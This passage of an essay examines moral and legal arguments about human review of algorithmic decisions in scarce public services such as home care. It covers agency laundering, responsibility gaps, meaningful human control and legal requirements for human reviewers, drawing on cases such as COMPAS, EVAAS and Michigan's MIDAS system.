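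Susienka anticipates part of this reply. She doubts that letting a person override the machine is enough, because psychological and institutional pressures favour accepting its output and because the arrangement still distances the decision-maker from the people affected. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and leaves the choice of cases to public deliberation. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that a person from a group that courts have treated unfairly might prefer it. The loss of respect is therefore one drawback to weigh against others, and she does not say how much it should count.

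### Reasons from those who govern

An applicant might care less about being seen than about whether the agency has any right to rank her by hospital risk. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, develops this concern into an argument about power:

1. People who use algorithms to settle, implement or enforce an institution's rules are governing those subject to the rules.
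2. Governing is permissible only if it is legitimate, the people doing it have proper authority, and reasonably competent members of the community can determine that both conditions hold.
3. Members of the community can determine this only if the people in power can explain their decision-making.
4. So people who govern with an algorithm must be able to explain their decisions to the community.

Lazar calls the last part of the second premise the publicity requirement. He applies it even to power used for good ends, because the power of some people over others is in tension with individual freedom, equality and collective self-determination. Software can also concentrate power. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The head of the company that makes COMPAS could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions by telling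 the engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Previously, anyone seeking that influence had to go through legislatures and courts.

Lazar identifies three obstacles to explanation: owners keep systems secret, the systems have too many parts for one person to follow, and learned models can find patterns that people cannot understand. Only the last is specific to machine learning; an agency could also keep a simple points table secret, for example.

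The explanation is primarily for the political community, which affects what it should contain. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes Lazar's reasoning that duties of explanation "are owed to the same people who are owed legitimacy and authority". According to the summary of his view in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), those in charge must reveal the decision rules and show that the training data are appropriate evidence, that the process is robust, and that the system makes the right decisions for the right reasons. The city agency would have to defend in public its use of hospital admissions as a target variable, and a sentence in each refusal letter could not do that. Lazar regards the individual's right to an explanation, which the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends, as separate and complementary.

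An obvious objection to Lazar's argument is that people are opaque too. A caseworker's stated reason may not be her real one, while a points table shows exactly how much a recent fall counts. This is a good objection to using his argument to defend unaided human discretion. But it doesn't refute his conclusion, because someone with authority must still adopt and defend the points table.

*Beyond transparency* raises a different problem, which is whether the usual explanations would give the public any control. It examines two kinds, published information about the system and counterfactuals, which tell a person what would have produced a different result. It argues that both promise to empower people but create problematic relationships of dependence. Counterfactuals are especially weak when the good is scarce. The agency can truthfully tell an applicant that a score of 63 would have got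 her a place this year, but the threshold may be higher next year. The paper proposes explanations that help the public scrutinise power and assign responsibility, which is compatible with Lazar's main point.

### Agency laundering

An organisation may be perfectly able to explain its choice and prefer not to. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), describe a way of avoiding the explanation, and their argument has this shape:

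1. Anyone who is morally responsible for a decision should give their real reasons when people with a legitimate interest ask for them.
2. An organisation can hand part of its decision to some other process, present that process as neutral or reliable, and so obscure its own part in the result.
3. People then question the process, and the organisation fails to account for what it did.
4. So the organisation commits a wrong, even if the result itself was defensible.

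They call this agency laundering, by analogy with mixing illegal cash into the takings of a legitimate business. In their invented example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish the study of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things released. She has the authority to do it herself but wants to avoid her colleagues' anger, so she hands the question to a committee she knows is hostile to the subject. When the phlogiston scholars complain, she tells them it was the committee's decision.

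In the first version of the story, the chair does wrong by pretending; delegation is not wrong in itself. Suppose instead that she sets up a committee because she believes in democratic government of the department, although she expects any full committee to vote the same way. She still owes her colleagues an account of why she set it up, but she can give an honest one.

Rubel and colleagues apply the idea to the Houston school district, which in 2012 set out to dismiss its least effective teachers. The district used EVAAS, a commercial system that scored teachers by their pupils' progress in standardised tests. In the first three years, the district "exited" 20% to 25% of the teachers the system rated ineffective. The teachers sued, and the court agreed that the district had violated their right to due process. The teachers could not audit their scores, because the method was proprietary,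 and there was no procedure for correcting clerical errors. The district said that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report. An applicant for home care could get the same answer, since correcting one score can move someone else below the threshold.

The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but measuring progress is different from measuring how much a teacher contributed to it. The American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such scores. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district obscured its own role and told teachers they were ineffective when this was probably not the reason for their scores. This case is less clear than the chair's, because she knew exactly what she was doing, whereas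 the district may have sincerely believed in its measure. Rubel and colleagues' definition does not require an intention to deceive, so it also covers organisations that have deceived themselves.

Rubel and colleagues contrast this with the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when imposing a sentence in the maximum range. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand because the judge had given independent reasons for it. It also barred courts from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues think this ruling left responsibility with the judges and so avoided agency laundering, though they admit that the judge might have invented his reasons to fit the score. If he had written only that he agreed with COMPAS, he would have failed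 to give an adequate account.

The best reply is that the wrong is real but human review doesn't cure it. The chair's committee was all people, and the definition allows the intermediary to be a "process, person, or entity". An organization could therefore launder its agency through the reviewer. If it gave her three minutes for each file and discouraged overrides, it could still tell an angry applicant that a qualified caseworker had made the decision. To prevent this, the organization has to disclose its choices, including how much time it gave her.

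### Losing the habit of deciding

The last argument concerns what happens to people who stop making decisions:

1. People keep their capacity for moral judgment, and their sense that decisions are their own, by making decisions.
2. Handing decisions to machines takes away that practice.
3. A society needs people who can judge its rules and feel responsible for them.
4. So people should keep making a substantial share of the morally serious decisions themselves.

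An article in MIT Sloan Management Review, drawing on an essay by Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, applies a version of this argument to organisations and daily life. It warns that people may stop asking what is right and ask instead what a calculation gives as correct. It argues that judgment also takes imagination and empathy, and depends on social and historical context. This worry is close to Weizenbaum's, but it is more about how people's habits gradually change than about the computer's reasons.

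Susienka connects the argument with democracy. She borrows the phrase "effective responsibility" from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracies break down when people feel shut out and stop believing that their contribution matters. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to a person in front of her may start to ask whether the law is right, but a machine never will, however many times it applies the law correctly. Similarly, a caseworker at the city agency who sees her fifth applicant that month with stable health but no ability to wash may realise that hospital admissions are the wrong target.

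One reply is that people have always delegated moral decisions, to arbitrators and doctors for instance, without losing the ability to make others. Susienka's argument sets no particular limit on delegation, since practice on some decisions may be enough. It also depends on an empirical claim about what people lose and how quickly, which Susienka offers as a reasonable expectation but does not measure. A token review would not help either, because a caseworker who confirms outputs all day gets little practice in judging, probably less than councillors who argue for three evenings about the value of w.

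### When it may be better to let a machine choose

Danaher questions the underlying assumption that human responsibility for hard choices is always good. He argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because many moral choices are tragic, each of the three ways people cope with them has serious drawbacks, and machines reduce the drawbacks of one of these ways, delegation.

Danaher defines a tragic choice as a conflict between obligations or values that no decision can fully resolve. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Some philosophers deny that this is a real dilemma, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Others would save whichever patient stands to gain more years of healthy life. Danaher follows Bernard Williams, who compared moral conflicts with conflicts of desire rather than conflicts of belief. If you believe you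 married on a Friday, the belief disappears when the calendar shows it was a Saturday, but if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and choose Aruba, the wish to be in New York remains as regret. The doctor's duty to the patient she did not save remains in a similar way. Danaher thinks this is common because values do not reduce to a single scale and no person can substitute for another. He says decisions about scarce resources often involve both problems.

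People can cope with a tragic choice by convincing themselves that it was not tragic. This spares them distress and lets them get on with the work, but it rewards ignorance and may stop working when they are reminded of the facts. They can take responsibility, which develops moral character but exposes them to guilt and to unfair blame from people who would have chosen differently. Or they can delegate, as two farmers do when they ask an arbitrator to divide a field. Delegation moves the burden to someone else, who may suffer for it. Danaher's example is social media moderators, who look at disturbing posts so that other users don't have to.

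A machine feels no distress, so delegating the decision to it spares people that distress. But people gain this advantage only if they accept that nobody has to answer for how the machine resolved the conflict. If critics trace the result back to an official and blame her, she bears the burden again.

Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices, and to systems that people have good reason to consider reliable and that deal with the moral trade-offs involved. He adds that delegation can still weaken people's moral agency, so they must keep enough decisions for themselves. He also excludes machines that could suffer.

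Danaher also answers the objection that a lottery would do the same job without any AI. He agrees that lotteries are sometimes right, but says people may want a method that weighs claims when some are stronger than others. Applicants A and B, who would gain 10 and 25 percentage points from a carer, have claims that differ in this way. Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating does not reduce responsibility at all. He argues that hospital managers who let a machine divide the budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the underlying choice could not be, and that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for a tragic choice.

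This last reply partly undermines his case for machines. If nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice, people could stop blaming the doctor, and she could keep making the decisions. Danaher thinks that habits of blame are hard to break and that machines might help, but this is a guess about psychology. He also suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable, because it hides the trade-offs that make people feel guilty. But someone has to check that the system handles those trade-offs acceptably, and opacity makes that harder. Such checks matter because some models in the kidney experiments followed priorities that nobody had chosen.

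Not every refusal is tragic, either. Recording "no foot problems" for an amputee is a mistake. The limit of 200 places comes from a budget, and an agency that called its refusals tragic could draw attention away from the people who set that budget. Danaher accepts that organisations might abuse the argument, so he wants open deliberation beforehand about whether a choice is tragic. He also suggests social insurance funds to compensate people for serious unexpected harm.

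### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq is sceptical of a right to a human decision, and his argument does not rely on tragic choices. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examines the possible justifications for such a right, finds each inadequate, and proposes a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

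Huq considers four grounds for a right to a human decision: human decisions might be more accurate across the population, individuals might have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, a machine's decision might be insufficiently reasoned or individualized, and automation might harm people other than the person it judges. He concludes that none of these supports a general right, although technical constraints can rule out a machine in particular settings. Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, reports that he finds no intrinsic moral objection to automated government and would limit it on technical and practical grounds. Huq would usually give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision instead. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 60 of every 100 people given a 60% probability of an outcome have that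 outcome. Huq's right is broader and is meant to also cover due process, privacy and discrimination.

His point about appeals is particularly relevant to scarce goods. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines that the parents who challenge their children's low grades are mostly wealthy. Even if the grades were correct, fallible human reviewers might raise some of them, which would increase the total number of errors. He concludes that review should consider the tool's overall performance and capacity for improvement as well as individual cases.

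Suppose the city agency refuses 800 applicants and 100 of them appeal, most of whom have relatives with time to help. The reviewer grants 30 appeals, of which ten correct a real mistake and 20 give places to people with weaker claims. The agency has then made ten more errors than it has corrected, not counting the people who lose their places to make room. These numbers are invented, and a good appeals process could do much better, but no one could tell a good process from a bad one just by counting successful appeals.

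A perfectly calibrated model can still predict the wrong thing, such as healthcare costs instead of need. An applicant entitled only to a well-calibrated prediction could not object to that. She also needs a way to challenge the target variable, and the part of Huq's proposal that deals with discrimination would help her only in some cases. An individual hearing can also bring out facts that overall statistics and audits of the model would miss, such as what an amputee knows about her own feet.

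### Accuracy, consistency and bias

Huq's position is based on the strong interest that people who need care have in a correct decision. Human allocators make errors and can be inconsistent and biased. If a machine makes fewer errors, an agency that insists on a human decision will deny care to some people who would otherwise have had it, for the sake of a principle that mainly benefits others. The comparison of judges with an algorithm shows that such an improvement over human decisions is at least possible, because the algorithm could reduce both crime and racial disparities in jail. Some legal scholars go further and propose a right to demand automation, or even a duty to automate, where the machine does better than people.

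Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will. They add that automation changes the decision itself, because it relies too heavily on what can be counted. Home-care records include falls and hospital admissions, but probably not whether a daughter who does the washing is close to exhaustion. A test of accuracy against those records would favour the machine partly because the test left out what a caseworker might have noticed.

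Consistency can also work against applicants. A colleague may correct for one caseworker's prejudice, but the same bias in an AI system may affect applicants in fifty other cities that bought the system. An auditor can find that pattern, though, and the developer can change the model, which is often easier than changing the habits of fifty caseworkers.

Public opinion is unlikely to settle the matter. *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may in time demand decisions by AI. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and sees it as a reason to ask why people trust one another so little. Experiments can test how often people and machines get such decisions right, separately and together.

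### A person in every case, or an author of the rule

These arguments support different arrangements, and most of them do not require a human in the loop in the strict sense.

| Argument | What would satisfy it | A person in every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to blame | Someone who chose the rule and takes responsibility for its results | No |
| Recognition respect | Someone who understands and endorses the decision about this applicant | Yes, when the stakes are high |
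| Reasons from those who govern | A body with authority over the rule that can explain it publicly | No |
| Agency laundering | An honest account from the organisation of what it chose | No |
| Skill and ownership | People who regularly make such decisions themselves | No, but in some cases |

A human author satisfies the argument about blame only if that person actually chose the rule. A manager who signs a contract for a model without knowing what it predicts has chosen only a supplier. To be the rule's author, she would need to know the target variable and the order of priority, and accept them as the agency's own. The same condition applies to the argument about reasons, because she cannot defend a rule to the public without knowing what it is.

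Recognition respect is the only one of the five that calls for a person in every high-stakes case, and it is also the hardest to satisfy with a quick review. A rushed caseworker can be in the loop without giving anyone the attention Susienka has in mind. An agency that accepts Susienka's argument must either pay for the time that attention takes or admit that it is giving up something of value to help more people.

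The choice also affects which files a reviewer should open. To catch errors, she should spend most of her time on records that look wrong and on cases near the threshold, where a small correction can change the result. But if the purpose is respect, the applicant ranked 900th has the same claim to her attention as the one ranked 201st, even though no plausible correction would get the 900th applicant a carer.

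## How accountability gets lost between people and machine

The arguments for a human decision depend on the city agency being able to find someone who understands the rule and can answer for its results. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that with some machines no such person exists.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias, a computer programmer who had turned to philosophy, started from the way people share out responsibility for ordinary machines:

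1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, and this gives the operator control. The operator answers for what the machine does within the specification, and the maker answers for any departure from it.
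3. A machine that learns while it is in use changes its own rules, so neither maker nor operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So neither has enough control for it to be fair to hold them responsible for what it then does.

Candles illustrate the second step. If someone burns down her house with a candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. For the third step, Matthias imagined an office tower lift that learns from the flow of passengers. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. Even if the manufacturer has proved that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, the lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors on the way, and nobody could have foreseen this one.

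Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to find a way to deal with harms for which nobody is to blame. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

How far this applies to home care depends on the software. If the agency uses a committee's points table, whoever wrote or coded the table is responsible for any error, and Matthias saw no responsibility gap there. If the agency instead trains a neural network once and uses the same version all year, it can test the network beforehand on thousands of old files. But nobody can tell what the network has learned by inspecting it, and the tests will miss whatever the testers did not think of. A model that retrains itself every week would be the closest equivalent to the lift, since two identical applicants could get different scores in March and April.

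The argument is weakest when it concludes that nobody is responsible for an error because nobody could have predicted that particular error. A drug company that knows its product harms one patient in 10,000 cannot say which patient, but it can decide whether to sell the drug. Matthias rejected this reply in a footnote, arguing that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this does not guarantee that a lift will run without errors, so the figure does not help decide who is responsible. He is right that the figure does not make any particular error foreseeable, but someone who knows the error rate and switches the system on has still made a choice with foreseeable results. Matthias also allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

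### Four gaps at one agency

Matthias was mainly concerned with blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that blame is only one of four kinds of responsibility that can be lost, and that this loss can occur without machine learning.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a culpability gap, which arises when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses to help a woman, who then falls at home. The developer tested the model and found no fault, the assessor filled in every field of the form, and the reviewer followed her instructions. The head of the agency bought a product that an independent body had certified. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on such excuses have less reason to be careful, that victims are less likely to get compensation, and that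 the public may look for a scapegoat.

People often ask about a decision without accusing anyone. The woman's daughter rings the caseworker and asks why her mother can't have a carer. The caseworker wants to explain, but she knows only that the score was 58. This is a moral accountability gap, in which people can no longer explain to one another why they acted as they did. It can arise even if the refusal was correct. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to her patient because the software behind it is opaque to her and largely opaque to its designers.

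Public officials also owe explanations to a forum, such as a council committee, that can question them and pass judgment. Suppose the committee asks why the model predicts hospital admissions. The agency's head passes the question to the contractor, who replies that the model is proprietary, which leaves a public accountability gap. Caseworkers used to have much discretion, and citizens could at least meet them. Software moves much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of American welfare systems, in which private contractors could not or would not explain failures. Data also pass through many organisations, so if an entry is wrong, the daughter may not know whether to complain to the hospital, the assessor or the agency.

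An active responsibility gap arises before anything has gone wrong, when the people who build or use a system do not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or realise it but lack the training or motivation to act. The agency's developer may believe that her work ends once the model predicts admissions accurately. The caseworker may know that she should question odd results, but accept them when her manager complains about delays. Some advisers in the Polish employment services faced similar pressure from managers who discouraged overrides.

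A remedy for one of these gaps can leave the others open. An insurance fund of the kind Danaher suggests could compensate the woman without anyone explaining the refusal. An explainable model would help the caseworker on the telephone, but an explanation after the fall does not show that anyone could have foreseen it. Blame does not always depend on an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a car company manager can legitimately be blamed for putting a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour.

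Replacing the model with a points table would not close all four gaps. The caseworker could explain the result if she had the table, but the contractor could keep it secret, and perhaps nobody would see updating it as their job. So the gaps depend at least as much on contracts and job descriptions as on the technology. Matthias later made a similar point, saying that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule" (The Irish Times, 2023).

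### The case that nothing is missing

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, and others accept it but see no harm in it. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates one. He disagrees both with pessimists, who want to scale back or halt the use of AI, and with optimists, who hope to bridge the gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, reach a similar conclusion. They argue that no one is to blame for some of the harms, and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. In their view, the real problem is to build machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable.

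On this view, the woman who fell either was unlucky or has a complaint against somebody who built, approved or chose the model. Two familiar standards help to decide which. If the head of the agency knew that nobody had tested the model on people who live alone, using it anyway was reckless. If the head did not know but should have asked, using it was negligent. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, reports Köhler and colleagues' argument that these two standards cover the vast majority of supposed gaps in accountability.

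Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges. Society accepts that a bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the same from AI if it reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person involved, and is held to a tolerance for failure as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this risks leaving the standard to engineers. They point out that courts have stopped relying only on doctors' opinions to decide what counts as medical negligence, partly because those opinions may reflect the profession's interests. Suppose the agency's developer says that an error rate of 3% is the best anyone can achieve, which means 30 wrong decisions among 1,000 applicants. The council still has to decide whether 30 is acceptable, and it needs to know whether most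 of those decisions affect one group, which nobody may have checked.

Peter Königs takes a middle position, granting that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denying that we need to see them as a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this makes no more sense than talking about calamities that don't bother anyone. That reply seems to settle only how to use the words. Someone who agrees with Königs could speak of "unblamed harms" and still ask what the victims have lost. An applicant for home care may lose little if she has nobody to blame for bad luck, but she loses something useful if she can't get an explanation or if her complaint changes nothing for the next applicant.

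Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace part of the dispute to disagreements about responsibility that predate AI, including how much weight to give attitudes such as resentment. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept defective and proposes to split it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The split has some merit, because an inquiry might discover who removed a field from the agency's form, but it can't identify who was in control if no one was.

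### Choosing to deploy, and answering in advance

The sceptics' most practical point is that officials choose to install a system like the agency's. Di Nucci, who criticises Danaher's account of delegation, would hold those officials fully responsible. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) illustrates his view with clinicians who use AI to run an equity-weighted lottery for scarce hospital resources. In his view, the clinicians are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board with the same weights.

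The example is convincing because the clinicians know the weights. A manager who buys a learned model may not know its weights, and if she doesn't, she has chosen a supplier but not the order of priority.

Lang and colleagues think that the gaps are real and that people can fill them voluntarily. Clinicians, medical institutions, programmers and their companies would each take on some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. Trystan Goetze makes a related proposal in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, published on the Blog of the APA. He compares the makers and users of a system with parents. When a child misbehaves, we expect the parents to apologise, explain and try to put things right, although they did not control what the child did. Similarly, Goetze expects the people behind a decision system to explain its decisions, and to replace the system if they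 can't.

The city council could adopt this idea before the agency sends any letters by naming an office that must explain every refusal, reopen cases where it finds an error, and pay for the consequences. Applicants would then have somebody to approach without a long argument about who was at fault.

But the office could not keep this promise without access to the model, which a contractor can obstruct, and money to correct mistakes, which a tight budget can rule out. Because the arrangement is voluntary, organisations that are careless with their systems may also be the least willing to adopt it. Accepting responsibility in advance also does not make an official guilty of anything. She can answer to the woman who fell, but someone who thinks victims need a wrongdoer to blame will say that part of the gap remains.

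### What a reviewer can and cannot know

Many organisations have a person review the machine's output instead. Matthias called this the trivial solution. In his example, a machine diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. If every machine could have an expert to supervise it, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. This objection applies only partly to home care. The agency does employ a caseworker, but it wants the software partly because she can't spend half an hour on each of 1,000 files.

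A reviewer with the final say appears to have control, but responsibility also requires knowledge. Berber and Mijić (2024) argue in *Understanding Moral Responsibility in Automated Decision-Making* that she may lack that knowledge. If she can't see how the system reached its recommendation, she can't easily judge whether the recommendation is justified.

Eva Schmidt describes such a case in the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* A company's recruitment software has a bias that appears only for rare combinations of race and gender. The developers tested for bias and found none, and a trusted independent body certified the system. The software then recommends rejecting a Black woman, and a recruiter who knows nothing of the bias follows the recommendation. Schmidt thinks we can't hold the recruiter responsible. She proposes explainable AI as a remedy. If the system reported that it had marked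 the applicant down for being a Black woman, the recruiter would know that following the recommendation would be discrimination.

Few biased systems would give such a plain explanation. Suppose the city agency's model underrates people who speak little English, because they call ambulances less often and so have fewer admissions on record. The explanation for a refusal would read "no emergency admissions in two years", which is true and looks reasonable. To find the flaw, somebody would have to compare hundreds of applicants and check what later happened to them. An auditor could do that in a few weeks, but a reviewer who opens one file at a time might miss the flaw for years.

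The reviewer is still responsible for some mistakes. Lang and colleagues add the usual condition that ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. If the file records that the applicant has lost a foot and the form lists "no foot problems", a reviewer who had time to read both should have noticed. She would also be to blame if the agency had warned her about the language problem and she forgot. But it would be unfair to blame her for missing a pattern that no single file could reveal.

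Even a reviewer who spots a possible error may have good reason to follow the machine. In Lang and colleagues' main example, a radiologist suspects a tumour is malignant, but software with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the software before and been wrong. Without it, he would have trusted his own judgment, but he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer.

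Suppose that when the agency's caseworker and its model disagree, the model is right eight times out of ten. In every ten disagreements, she will make two mistakes if she always defers to the model and eight if she always overrides it, so deferring is the better policy unless she can tell which cases are the exceptions. But each of the two applicants she fails by deferring can point to the file and ask why she ignored her own doubts.

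The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the reviewer's position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the passengers, and a person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a system she had little control over. The agency's reviewer is exposed to this blame because her name is on the refusal, while the people who set her three minutes per file and chose the target variable aren't named on anything the applicant will see. If the agency puts her there to deflect questions about its own choices, that is also agency laundering, but she can end up in the same position without anyone planning it.

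### Many small contributions

Responsibility can also be spread so widely that it seems to belong to nobody. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. According to Berber and Mijić, better records don't always solve it, because harm can arise from the way people's actions combine even when everyone has met their obligations.

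Suppose an applicant needs a score of 62 to get a carer, and would score 70 if the agency had complete information about her. The designer of the form left out falls at night, which lowers her score by three points. An analyst treated missing hospital records as if there had been no admissions, which lowers it by another three. A developer limited the effect of age to avoid discrimination, which lowers it by three more. She scores 61 and is refused. If any one of the three had chosen differently, she would have scored 64 and got a carer, yet each can truthfully tell her that their own choice would not have led to a refusal without the others.

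Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that such a case has too many responsible people rather than too few. He separates responsibility from blame and defines it as being answerable, which means that others can reasonably ask for your reasons. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault. Kiener borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not prevent it.

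Kiener extends this to people who contribute only slightly to a harm. If the designer, the analyst and the developer all had a duty to guard against wrongful refusals, all three are answerable to the applicant, and none can excuse themselves by pointing to the others. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody has to explain anything, but the applicant still needs to know whom to ask first. Kiener suggests that it may be right to start with the people who bear more responsibility, which doesn't help when they share it equally. Without an office that has to collect the answers, she could spend months going from one person to the next.

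### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, offers a fuller answer. They use a version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018, which sets two conditions for the whole arrangement of people, software and organisation.

Tracking requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. The city agency can test part of this. If the councillors believe that being unable to wash is a reason to give someone a carer, the agency can change "washes unaided" to "cannot wash" in an applicant's file and see whether the applicant moves up the list. If the model responds only to the risk of hospital admission, the applicant may hardly move. A reviewer could fix this if they had the time and authority to correct the ranking, since people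 in the arrangement can respond to reasons that the software doesn't.

Tracing requires at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design, development and use, who knows enough about what the system can and can't do. She must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role. At the agency, the contractor's engineer may know the model's weaknesses but have no idea that anyone expects her to answer for refusals. The head of the agency accepts that role but knows nothing about the model. The agency fails the condition because neither person meets both requirements.

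These conditions differ from the loop terms, which describe when a person acts. A reviewer who must approve every letter is in the loop, but the agency can still fail both conditions. Conversely, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some systems operating without supervision can be under meaningful human control.

Tracing also offers a reasonable answer to Matthias. If a person knows that the model is opaque and that testing may have missed something, and she can refuse to use it, she can fairly be held responsible for taking that risk, even if she did not foresee each error.

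Tracking is harder to satisfy when the good is scarce, because the relevant people have conflicting reasons. The treasurer may want to prevent expensive admissions, while the councillors want to help the people in the worst condition. No arrangement can follow both reasons when they favour different applicants, so somebody must first decide which reason takes priority. Tracing is weak in a different way, because an organisation can satisfy it on paper by sending one employee on a course and naming her as responsible. Unless she can also change or stop the system, she is in a moral crumple zone despite her training.

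### Whom people blame

*In the loop, out of sync* reports two online experiments, with 780 participants in total, on whom people hold responsible when an AI system makes a mistake. Participants read about a hospital where an AI system for sorting emergency patients misclassified a patient, who died a preventable death. They then rated the moral responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

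The first experiment, with 260 participants, varied whether the nurse was in the loop, on the loop or out of it. The difference between in the loop and on the loop hardly affected anyone's rating, although scholars and regulators pay it a great deal of attention. Taking the nurse out of the loop clearly changed the ratings of all the people involved. Her ratings changed most, by more than 1.39 standard deviations, compared with more than 0.73 for the IT staff and the board. The AI system's ratings stayed effectively the same.

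The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the hospital met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more. The paper calls this effect pronounced, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board, after allowing for the other factors. The nurse's rating did not change significantly, even though the hospital had given her a badly designed system.

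This fits the idea that people treat the operator as a moral crumple zone. But the experiments used short invented stories about a single hospital, and they measured opinions rather than what happens to staff after a real death. People may also react differently to a refusal of home care than to a death in an emergency department. If they judge the two alike, the agency's reviewer could not expect much sympathy for having worked with a poor model, and pointing out that she was only on the loop would not help her much.

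## What laws require of the human reviewer

Several legal systems now require a person to be involved before software's rankings of people take effect, or give the people ranked a right to reach a person afterwards. Few of these rules state what that person should achieve. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that without a stated purpose, nobody can tell whether adding a human has improved the system or whether the regulation has worked.

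### What a reviewer may be for

Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes for a human reviewer, and one reviewer may serve several at once. The most obvious is correction. A reviewer can catch a factual mistake, such as the entry "no foot problems" for an amputee. She can adjust a recommendation that suits most people but not this patient, for example when software assumes that blood transfusions are an option for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. She can also look for bias against a group, although she may not detect it by reviewing files one at a time.

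In Michigan, human review seems to have reduced false accusations of fraud, but many remained. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't answer. A later audit found that 93% of the automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed, so review may not explain the whole gap. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but a process with a 44% error rate would still meet that requirement.

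A reviewer may also serve purposes that have little to do with accuracy, such as giving the applicant reasons, taking over when the system breaks down, or showing respect. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two claims about respect. The stronger one, which is close to Susienka's, is that a decision is more humane simply because a human makes it. The weaker one is that the reviewer matters because she can listen to the applicant and consider their circumstances, so a reviewer who does neither adds nothing.

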